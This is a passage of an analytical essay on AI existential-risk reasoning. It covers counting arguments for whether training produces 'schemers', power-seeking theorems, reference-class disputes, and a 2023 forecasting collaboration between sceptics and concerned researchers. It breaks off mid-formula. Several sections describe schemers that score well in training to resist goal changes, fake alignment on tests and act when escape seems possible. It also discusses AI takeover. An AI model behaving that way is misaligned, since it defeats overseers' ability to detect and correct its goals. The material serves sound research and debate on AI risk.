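The most detailed dispute about counting concerns scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated a probability of about 25% that standard training methods would produce a schemer. This estimate is conditional on those methods producing a system that is somewhat more capable than people, pursues its goals coherently, and understands its own situation and training.

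Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps, each meant to improve its score. Suppose the score, or reward, depends on how many gold coins the system collects during a training episode. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. Its goal must be to get coins in that episode, the reward itself, or something closely correlated with the coins.

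A schemer's goal can be paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it is long-term. The schemer collects coins because a good score helps it pursue that goal later, for instance by preventing further training from changing the goal. This assumes that scheming is a good way to gain power, which Carlsmith thinks is uncertain.

According to the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer simply because more of the possible high-scoring systems are schemers than non-schemers. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because training may favour one kind of system over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a diner who prefers Mexican food may still choose a Mexican restaurant.

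He also shows that a huge imbalance in numbers can matter less than it seems. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training could halve the set of goals still in play, a hundred steps would be enough to cancel the imbalance. The training of a very large model may involve more than a million. He invented the 2¹⁰⁰ and based the million on an informal conversation. But the hundred steps help only if they favour non-schemers, and rewarding good behaviour can't do this by itself if schemers behave just as well. Something else would have to separate them, such as the computation used by a schemer's extra reasoning.

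Carlsmith finds a looser version, the hazy counting argument, persuasive. He reasons that there are many ways for a system to become a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters. He wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a system seeks high reward to get the laboratory's staff a pay rise, since that requires one peculiar goal. He calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and suspects that it may persuade him partly because he has heard so much discussion of scheming.

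### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A network overfits if it gives the right answers on its training examples and poor ones on new examples. A network that does well on new examples has to implement a fairly specific rule, while one that overfits can give almost any answers to them. There are far more ways to overfit, so by this argument training should nearly always produce networks that overfit.

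They illustrate this with a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. The number of ways that get all 992 training examples right and answer the remaining pairs arbitrarily also has about 430 million digits. The proportion of these that get even half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute, yet real networks do learn to solve new problems.

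Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced networks that overfit badly by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many had parameters close to those of an ordinary network that got 98.5% of new examples right. Ordinary training passed near these bad networks without ending up at one, so it doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training examples.

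This is a strong objection to the strict argument, but Belrose and Pope also put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high number doesn't by itself support a low one, so their estimate has to rest on the other evidence they offer, some of which is about how networks learn. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. The estimate also isn't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 25%, because his assumes a capable system with coherent goals and theirs covers future AI systems in general.

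The philosopher Michael Huemer would apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else, which offers one way to defend counting goals. If an AI system had a separate component that stored its goal and drove its behaviour, one could count goals but not behaviours, and the comparison with overfitting would fail. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view and deny that AI systems will be built like this. They think a system learns many habits suited to different situations, and that its "goal" is a summary people give of those habits. Carlsmith answers that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. Whether a trained AI system has goals of this kind is a factual question.

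### Counting programs instead of behaviours

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the comparison with overfitting counts behaviours, meaning complete sets of answers, when it should count the programs or parameter settings that produce them. Many different programs can produce the same behaviour. For example, a short program that draws a straight line will still draw it however much useless code someone adds. Many more programs therefore produce a simple behaviour than a complicated one.

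Counting programs correctly predicts that the network will learn to add, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a computer's memory is filled with random bits and run as a program. If the rule for addition takes 1,000 bits, about one filling in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ begins with it, since the rest of the memory can contain anything. A program that instead reads its answers from the random bits has to get all 992 training problems right by luck. Each answer contains about 14 bits of information, so only about one filling in 2¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ will do this. Addition is therefore about 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as all the arbitrary answers together, although it is a single behaviour and there are innumerable others.

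This count can still favour schemers. The program that answers at random has to match every training answer by luck, but a capable schemer can work out what its trainers want. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay imagined a program that contains the words "The goal is" and completes the sentence with the random bits that follow. Almost all completions give the system a strange goal, but it could still answer well in training with any of these goals. So if we count programs, the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't show that the argument for scheming fails too.

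The same commenter granted that counting programs by length ignores how long they take to run. A deceiver needs extra computation to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, though the commenter thought this might be very weak evidence against scheming. A second commenter asked what the counting contributes once some programs get more weight than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6.

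A real network isn't a random program, and its possible parameter settings are much harder to count. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued that anyone making a valid counting argument would have to estimate what share of those settings produce schemers, weighting each setting by how often training reaches it. He quoted Hubinger as agreeing that nobody understands the settings well enough to do this. Hubinger's reply therefore weakens the comparison with overfitting, but it doesn't provide a probability of scheming.

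Carlsmith defended his hazy argument differently, with an analogy. Suppose you know only that a man ate out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. You should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Then you learn that last week he had a choice of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Carlsmith doubts that this should much change your view of what the man ate. Similarly, the discovery that networks don't overfit may be only weak evidence about whether they scheme.

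The size of the change depends on what the golf reveals about how the diner chooses. Suppose you start with a 50% credence that he picks a venue at random, and a 50% credence that he first picks a type of venue, with each of the three equally likely. Your probability for Chinese food is

½ × 1000/1101 + ½ × 1/3 ≈ 62%

The golf is more probable if he picks by type, so your credence that he does rises to about 79% and your probability for Chinese food falls to about 46%. That is a noticeable change, but Chinese food remains a serious possibility. If he kept avoiding the most numerous venues week after week, the probability would approach one third. Networks have avoided overfitting on a wide variety of tasks, so their record resembles many such weeks more than one. (The final one third is an equal share too, this time among the three cuisines.)

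Carlsmith accepts that direct evidence about what training favours would matter far more than any count. If we know that a diner loves Mexican food and hates Chinese food, the number of each kind of restaurant hardly matters for predicting where they will eat. Carlsmith asks which feature favoured by training would also rule out schemers. Simplicity, an obvious candidate, might not rule them out, because a schemer could have a simple goal.

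### Whether friendly goals are rare on every measure

In May 2026, a forum writer used Bertrand's problem to criticise counts of AI goals. A future AI system will be complicated, and describing it only by its goals is like describing a chord only by its midpoint. How common friendly goals appear to be depends on the description used. The writer compared this to the way a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

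A commenter replied that this matters only if the descriptions lead to different conclusions, and that friendly goals are rare on almost every reasonable description. This would be a good answer if true, because if every sensible way of measuring goals put friendly ones below one in a million, it would hardly matter which was correct. Bertrand's three probabilities, by contrast, run from 1/4 to 1/2. The commenter's example was a very large language model. Each parameter can take only a finite number of values, so all the possible settings could in principle be counted. Some would produce a superintelligent system, and the commenter expected only a tiny share of those systems to be friendly. Making friendly systems common would require building a lot of specific information into the weights.

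The forum writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because "almost every reasonable measure" depends on a way of counting measures, which someone also has to choose. The writer also offered a counterexample from biology, supposing that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful to them. So a result that makes up a tiny share of the possibilities can still be common if the process favours it.

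The commenter's claim may well be right for networks with randomly chosen parameters, but it doesn't apply to networks trained on human data. Developers train a language model to predict human writing and then to give answers that people approve of. Both steps put very specific information about people into the parameters, which is what the commenter said would be needed to make friendly systems common. Human writing is full of descriptions of what people value, so a system has to learn a great deal about those values to predict it well.

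However, a system can know what people value without caring about it. Carlsmith notes that schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, since a system can use its concept of honesty either to be honest or to seem honest. If a trained system had a million concepts, each equally likely to become its goal, and only one would suit people, the chance of a good goal would be one in a million. But halving the options twenty times narrows a million concepts to about one, so even mild pressure from training could overcome those odds if it favored the right concept. Training on human data makes friendly goals much easier to reach than they are for a random network, but this doesn't show that training will reach them.

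The commenter's own numbers support this conclusion. The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at something like 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. Training on human text might raise it to about 20%, and later training to perhaps 50%. The commenter offered these only as an illustration, using the first numbers that came to mind. Even so, the final 50% comes from a judgement about training, and the original count has almost no influence on it.

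Someone could respond to these problems by refusing to give any probability. The commenter tested that position with a hypothetical bet, taken by someone not personally at risk, that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would accept it is treating survival as at least slightly probable. The forum writer conceded that the bets people would take reveal probabilities of some kind, but said they would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds. The problems with counting are a good reason to treat a probability as tentative, but not a good reason to refuse to give one.

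### Random goals in the power-seeking theorems

Mathematical work on power-seeking also depends on how one counts goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. "Most" here means most of the ways to assign the same rewards to different states, with each way counted once. For example, suppose an agent can end up shut down, in a library or in a garden, and these states are worth 1, 2 and 3 points in some order. Shutdown is the best state in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be more likely in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward.

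Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reverses the result by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states in the example above, the highest of six different rewards is in Dreamland two thirds of the time. The same kind of theorem then implies that most reward functions favour giving up the outside world. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the four sheep-counting states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but notes that accepting it means abandoning the kind of counting that supported the original conclusion.

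In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorems to many agents that choose imperfectly. This removes one unrealistic assumption, but a claim about most settings still depends on how those settings are weighted. Turner no longer thinks the theorems support predictions about trained systems, and he later jokingly described the counting arguments in two of his papers as irrelevant.

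In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow also supposes that an agent's basic desires are picked at random. According to Thorstad, Gallow too finds that a superintelligent agent may tend to favour choices that keep options open. But Gallow argues that taking power from people might close options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. He adds that a tendency to preserve options isn't a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Even the weaker tendency applies to a trained system only if training distributes desires roughly as Gallow's random choice does.

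### What to use in place of counting

Ana and Ben can separate the count from the rest of their disagreement by writing their views as odds. Suppose, for simplicity, that what happens after advanced AI arrives depends only on its goals. Ana gives a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case, which is odds of 2 to 3. Ben gives 90%, or 9 to 1. Each can reach those odds by multiplying the odds for a randomly chosen goal by the effect of training:

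odds of a good goal = odds before training × effect of training

If both start from one good goal in a million, Ana must think training improves the odds about 670,000-fold, and Ben about 9 million-fold. If both start from even odds, Ana must think training multiplies them by two thirds, and Ben must think it multiplies them by 9. In both cases Ben's multiplier is 13.5 times Ana's, so the count doesn't affect the size of their disagreement as long as they both use the same one. To resolve it, they have to look at the process that produces the goals, which means the data, the behaviour that training rewards and the kinds of solution that networks tend to learn.

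Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The system learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem. The system learned the intended rule, even though a vast number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training data. Someone who understood the training could have predicted the original mistake, because going right and collecting the coin earned the same reward. Counting the possible rules would not have revealed that the system would make this mistake or that it would be so easy to correct.

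The result can't settle the dispute about scheming, because a simple game-playing system doesn't know it is in training and can't make long-term plans to deceive anyone. Thorstad argues that more capable systems are less likely to misunderstand their goals, because they train on a far wider range of situations. To illustrate, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

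GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about its goals. A model that cares about people would refuse, and so would a schemer that knows what its developers want to hear. As Carlsmith points out, schemers pretend to be aligned on tests designed to reveal their motives. Ana and Ben will learn more from tests in which a system believes it has a real chance to gain power, or from methods that examine its internals directly.

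## Checking claims about the default outcome and the burden of proof

Since Ana and Ben can't work out what to expect by counting goals, each may try to put the burden of proof on the other. Ana says that catastrophe is the default outcome of advanced AI and asks Ben to prove that it will be safe, while Ben says that safety is the default and asks Ana to prove that it won't be. Nobody can prove either claim about systems that don't exist yet, so both think they have won the argument.

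### Three meanings of "default"

"Default" sometimes means what will happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in 2017 that the default outcome is for AGI to wipe out all value in the universe, "if we do not work hard and carefully now on AGI safety". Someone who expects people to work hard and carefully can accept this claim and still be optimistic. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if nobody tries to prevent one, but at 22% overall.

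"No special effort" is hard to define for AI. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid would hit the Earth if nobody tried to divert it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. No clear line separates this ordinary work from a special effort.

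A default can also be an expectation based on past cases. Most days in the Sahara are dry, so a forecaster expects tomorrow to be dry, but will change the forecast if clouds gather.

Finally, a default can be the claim that stands until someone refutes it. A court treats the accused as innocent until the prosecution proves guilt. Jurors who think there is a 70% chance that the accused is guilty should still acquit, and the acquittal gives them no reason to lower that estimate. A burden of proof determines what people should do when nobody has proved anything, but it doesn't change the probabilities.

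People go wrong when they establish a default in one of these senses and then use it in another. Ben may point out that no past invention has killed everyone, and then refuse to change his 1% estimate until Ana proves him wrong. But a past record is only a starting point, and evidence far short of proof should change the estimate. Ana may show that careless developers would cause a disaster, and then assume that disaster is just as probable with careful ones.

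### Cowen's radical agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology. He gave the example of the printing press, saying that people in Gutenberg's day had no real idea what it would bring, from the scientific revolution to the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction caused by AI, as a distant possibility.

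Cowen also thought that the longer people discuss AI and reason about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they tend to become. His explanation was that destroying things is easier than creating them, and destruction is easier to describe. Anyone can imagine a society blowing up, but few people can explain how it would hold together after a great change.

He expected readers to ask whhe would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground. Most Americans alive today have known only American dominance and slow technological change, and he expected the slow change to end soon, and perhaps the dominance too. He therefore thought people should ask what they would gain from the upheaval. He thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and he preferred American leadership in AI to Chinese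 leadership. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", but he supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, presented Cowen's essay as a call for humility about predictions. But Cowen was less humble in his own forecast about the long-term effects of a radical technology, since he expected the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably.

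### Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accused Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander had trouble finding a strong version of the argument, so he tried three. He tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

One version of the argument is that things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, and the evidence about AI is too uncertain to outweigh that record. Alexander answered that there is no such record for alien starships or for AI more intelligent than people.

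Another version treats extinction as one of perhaps a hundred possibilities and so gives it a probability of 1%. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, or customers for uranium, and anyone who kept inventing stories could push the risk below 0.5%. This argument again gives equal weight to every item on an arbitrary list, here in order to reassure.

The last version gives a probability of zero to anything that nobody has proved. Alexander recalled doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had studied whether it could. He thinks people without proof should make a best guess. His own guess was a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction. He complained that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

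Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make an outcome safe, but it is less clear that Cowen said it did. Cowen argued that people should go ahead because they can't stand still. Even if they can't, they may still be able to choose a safer way forward or delay. Suppose rapid development has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and slower development a 10% chance. Neither keeps the world as it was, and the slower course is better unless the delay does more harm than the extra 10 points of risk. If nobody can estimate these numbers, uncertainty doesn't support the faster course either. To support it, Cowen needs his claims about China and the failure of international cooperation, which are also forecasts.

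Alexander's reply does not refute Cowen's point that a detailed story about how AI kills everyone is probably false, however plausible each step sounds. But many different stories end in extinction. Suppose there are a hundred stories about the future, each with a probability of 1%. If two of them end in extinction, its probability is 2%, and if sixty do, it is 60%. Refuting one story about an engineered virus removes one percentage point. The same reasoning applies to stories in which AI cures every disease and everyone prospers. To conclude that extinction is unlikely because each story is improbable, Cowen would have to show that few of the stories end in extinction.

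### Does uncertainty favour catastrophe?

Some critics used Cowen's argument against him, saying that a true agnostic should expect catastrophe. This is the counting argument again, and it has the same faults.

Doubt about one's own reasoning should usually pull an extreme estimate towards the middle, whichever end it started from. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that anyone assessing a risk has to allow for errors in the assessment itself. Suppose a sceptic's analysis puts the risk at 0.1%, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, and would put the risk at 10% if it were. Her overall estimate should be

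0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times the figure from her analysis. A pessimist whose analysis gives 95% might think there is a 30% chance that it is flawed, and put the risk at 20% if it is. His overall estimate should be

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%

So the same kind of doubt should worry the sceptic and reassure the pessimist.

A forum writer has suggested that people worry most about the existential risks that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a risk might reasonably give it a 10% probability and think there is a 90% chance that understanding it better would make them less worried. Good models can provide that understanding for risks like climate change but not yet for misaligned AI, so the worry about AI remains. This may explain why the worry is so widespread, but it doesn't show that the worry is too great. Expecting to be reassured later is not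 a reason to lower the estimate now. If there is a 90% chance that better understanding would lower the estimate to 1%, the original 10% makes sense only if there is also a 10% chance that it would raise the estimate to 91%.

A better argument for pessimism starts from the fact that the people who build AI don't know whether they can control it. When The Free Press republished Cowen's essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the editor's introduction quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. He said developers shouldn't scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

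A passenger who knows nothing about aircraft can board calmly because the engineers understand the plane. If the engineers can't explain why it should land safely, their ignorance is evidence about the plane itself. Suppose AI developers are three times as likely to be this unsure about a dangerous system as about a safe one. Ben thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe once advanced AI arrives. If he hasn't already taken the developers' uncertainty into account, he should move from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance.

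Ben could reply that steam engines ran for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Some boilers exploded, but engineers were still able to improve the design. How much AI builders' ignorance matters therefore depends on whether the first serious failures of advanced AI will be small enough to learn from, which is one of the questions on which LeCun and Yampolskiy disagreed.

### The reference class problem

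A person who bases a forecast on past cases has to decide which cases count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose a fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons wants to know her chance of reaching eighty. Smokers die earlier than average and marathon runners probably die later. If she looked only at people who resemble her in every respect, she would be the only member of the class and would have no past cases to base a forecast on.

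*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that every major account of probability, not just frequentism, faces the reference class problem in some form. Frequentists define a probability as the frequency of something within a class, so they have to choose the class. People who count equally possible cases have to choose a list of cases. Those who think of probability as the support that evidence gives to a claim have to say which evidence, and those who think of it as a physical tendency have to say which set-up has the tendency. People who treat probabilities as personal credences can avoid the problem by allowing any credences that are consistent with each other, but then their account gives no advice about which credence to hold. If they add that credences should match known frequencies, they too have to choose a class.

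Even if Ana's 60% for catastrophe after advanced AI arrives is only a credence, she still has to decide which objective considerations should determine it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes the same point about a doctor who treats a patient's probability as a credence.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can make the reference class problem much smaller across many predictions made at once. But those tools can't solve it for an individual case, such as the arrival of advanced AI.

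### Inventions, species and prophecies

Alexander contrasts two reference classes. By his rough count, there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none of them killed humanity. About a dozen times, a more intelligent species has followed an earlier one, as *Homo erectus* followed *Homo habilis*, and he says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time. He endorses neither class. He calls this game "reference class tennis" and thinks anyone who picks a class has to argue for it.

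The table adds a third class that sceptics often use. Its last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next case will have a given outcome as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k of n past cases had that outcome. The rule keeps a short record from implying certainty, but it initially assumes that all possible long-run frequencies are equally likely.

| Class | Past cases | Cases that ended in extinction | Estimate for the next case |
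|---|---|---|---|
| Major inventions | About 100 | 0 | 1/102 ≈ 1% |
| More intelligent successor species | About 12 | 12, for the earlier species | 13/14 ≈ 93% |
| Predictions of doom | Nobody has a full list | 0 | No usable figure |

Past inventions did nothing until someone used them, but advanced AI could make plans and carry them out, and it could do the work that every earlier technology needed people to do. Narrowing the reference class to AI doesn't help much because, as titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few deaths from AI to establish a good trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from the systems that exist today.

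The class of successor species has other weaknesses. No earlier species designed its successor or chose what to teach it. Fossils also don't show that each new species killed off the last, and *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have shared East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years. If the class includes every species that has had to live alongside people, the frequency of extinction falls sharply. Many large mammals are extinct, but chimpanzees survive, and people decide how much forest they keep. That record supports Ana's entry for survival without control better than her entry for extinction. *The God Test* claims that AI is the first new form of intelligence in the history of life to rival ours, which would leave the class with no members.

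The many false predictions of doom are a reason not to be impressed by a warning alone, but they don't refute the argument behind it. The introduction to Cowen's republished essay raises the possibility that people will one day remember Hinton alongside those who said the typewriter would ruin romance, but a category that includes both warnings is too broad to be useful. Predictions of human extinction have all been false so far, but that record is weaker evidence than it seems, because they would have been false in any world where someone was left to check. The same problem weakens the record of past inventions as evidence of safety, though less, because dangerous inventions would probably have caused smaller disasters first. Warnings about smaller disasters do sometimes come true, as the early ones about the coronavirus did.

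### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates and policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think that no reference class is good enough to justify a probability of human extinction from AI. They concede that no reference class is perfect, and that the difference between AI and other cases is one of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% if it used a different set of past accidents, but the estimate would still be accurate enough for the insurer's purposes. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

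A forecaster without a reference class might still have a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have seen thousands of small impacts. They know roughly how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often large impacts occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop.

The remaining guide to the default outcome is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other about risks to humanity. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

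Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record of past forecasts can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be confident that the first was better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores separately. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Someone who gave 1% to each of a thousand independent one-in-a-million events would expect about ten to happen and would almost certainly see none.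 Forecasters could therefore test whether they exaggerate rare risks in general, but the test would not show whether they exaggerate the risk from AI, because good judgement about ordinary rare events may not carry over. This makes the reference class problem the more serious obstacle.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge in a note that there are reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. They defend this omission by saying that "the burden of evidence is thus asymmetric", because people are using high estimates to justify laws that restrict freedom. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*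 (2023), Cowen similarly argues that those who fear AI need a more convincing case before the state takes on more power.

This default assigns the burden of proof, as in a courtroom, and it is a reasonable principle for a free society. It can determine which laws a government should pass while the dispute continues, but it can't show that the estimates are too high. The burden could also go elsewhere. Many countries, for example, make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, because patients would be the ones harmed by a mistake.

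A government that ignores the probabilities still acts as if it had made a judgment about them. Suppose a law is justified only if the chance of extinction from AI this century is above 2%. The median AI expert's estimate would justify the law, but the median superforecaster's wouldn't. A government that rejects both estimates and does nothing acts as if the chance were below 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens that last claim, since it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it reliably. The commenter agreed that policies should help if the risk is low, but wanted them to help if it is high as well. Independent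 audits might help in both cases, while a long ban on new models would probably not help if the risk is low.

Other replies to Narayanan and Kapoor were weaker. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. But the two researchers accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and object only to using estimates of extinction risk from AI in public policy. A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers make forecasters accountable, since others can see who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI progress can be useful, but doubt that predicting it well shows any skill at predicting extinction.

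### Stating the class and the adjustment

Ana and Ben can at least show their choices by each stating a reference class, the frequency it gives, and how far they have moved from that frequency because AI is different. The table uses their probabilities of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives, counting loss of control as a catastrophe. The estimates from their reference classes still apply if none of the hundred inventions took control from people and none of the earlier species kept control.

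| | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Major inventions | More intelligent successor species |
| Estimate from the class | 1% | 93% |
| Own estimate | 10% | 60% |
| Change in the odds | Up 11-fold | Down 9-fold |
| Change needed from the other's class | Down 117-fold | Up about 150-fold |

The odds from the two classes differ about 1,300-fold, but Ana's and Ben's own odds differ only 13.5-fold because both have already adjusted for ways AI is unlike the cases they started from. Ben raised his odds because AI can act without people, and Ana lowered hers because people design AI and can test it.

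The last row of the table gives the best test of the two estimates. If Ben knows enough about what makes AI special, he should be able to start from Ana's class, successor species, and still reach 10%. To do that, he would need reasons to reduce the odds of catastrophe 117-fold. If he can defend only a 10-fold reduction, he arrives at odds of 1.3 to 1, or about 57%, so his estimate depends heavily on where he starts. Ana likewise has to try to reach her 60% from major inventions. If she can defend only a 15-fold increase, she arrives at about 13%. Until they find better reasons for their adjustments, each should report the whole range, which is 10% to 57% for Ben and 13% to 60% for Ana.

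## Finding observations that would change both parties' minds

Ana's and Ben's ranges are wide and overlap almost completely, and more argument about inventions and species is unlikely to narrow them much. They can instead look for a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's credence in the disputed claim. A crux is most useful if the answer will arrive within a few years and each of them can write down beforehand how it would change their credence.

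The best-documented search for such questions took place in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change each side's mind. *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

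### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The study grew out of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts by Hadshar's count. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk, so the institute ran the follow-up study with fewer people and much more discussion.

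The study recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks. In each call, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together.

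The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would be answered by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

The disputed claim was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. Ana's future, in which humans survive without control, would not count.

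| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 250-fold to 167-fold, but the conversations caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

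Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each side's list of the other's best arguments largely matched the other's own list. Sceptics could explain why a wide range of goals might lead an AI to seek power, and concerned participants could explain why killing everyone would be hard. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

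### How much an answer is worth

Most of the answers might not arrive for seven years, so the researchers needed a way to rank the questions in the meantime. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already complained in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. A question is a poor proxy if its answer would hardly change anyone's estimate, or if only a very unlikely answer would change it much.

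The study's value of information (VOI) therefore weights the size of each change by the probability of the answer that would cause it:

VOI = P(yes) × D(estimate if yes, estimate now) + P(no) × D(estimate if no, estimate now)

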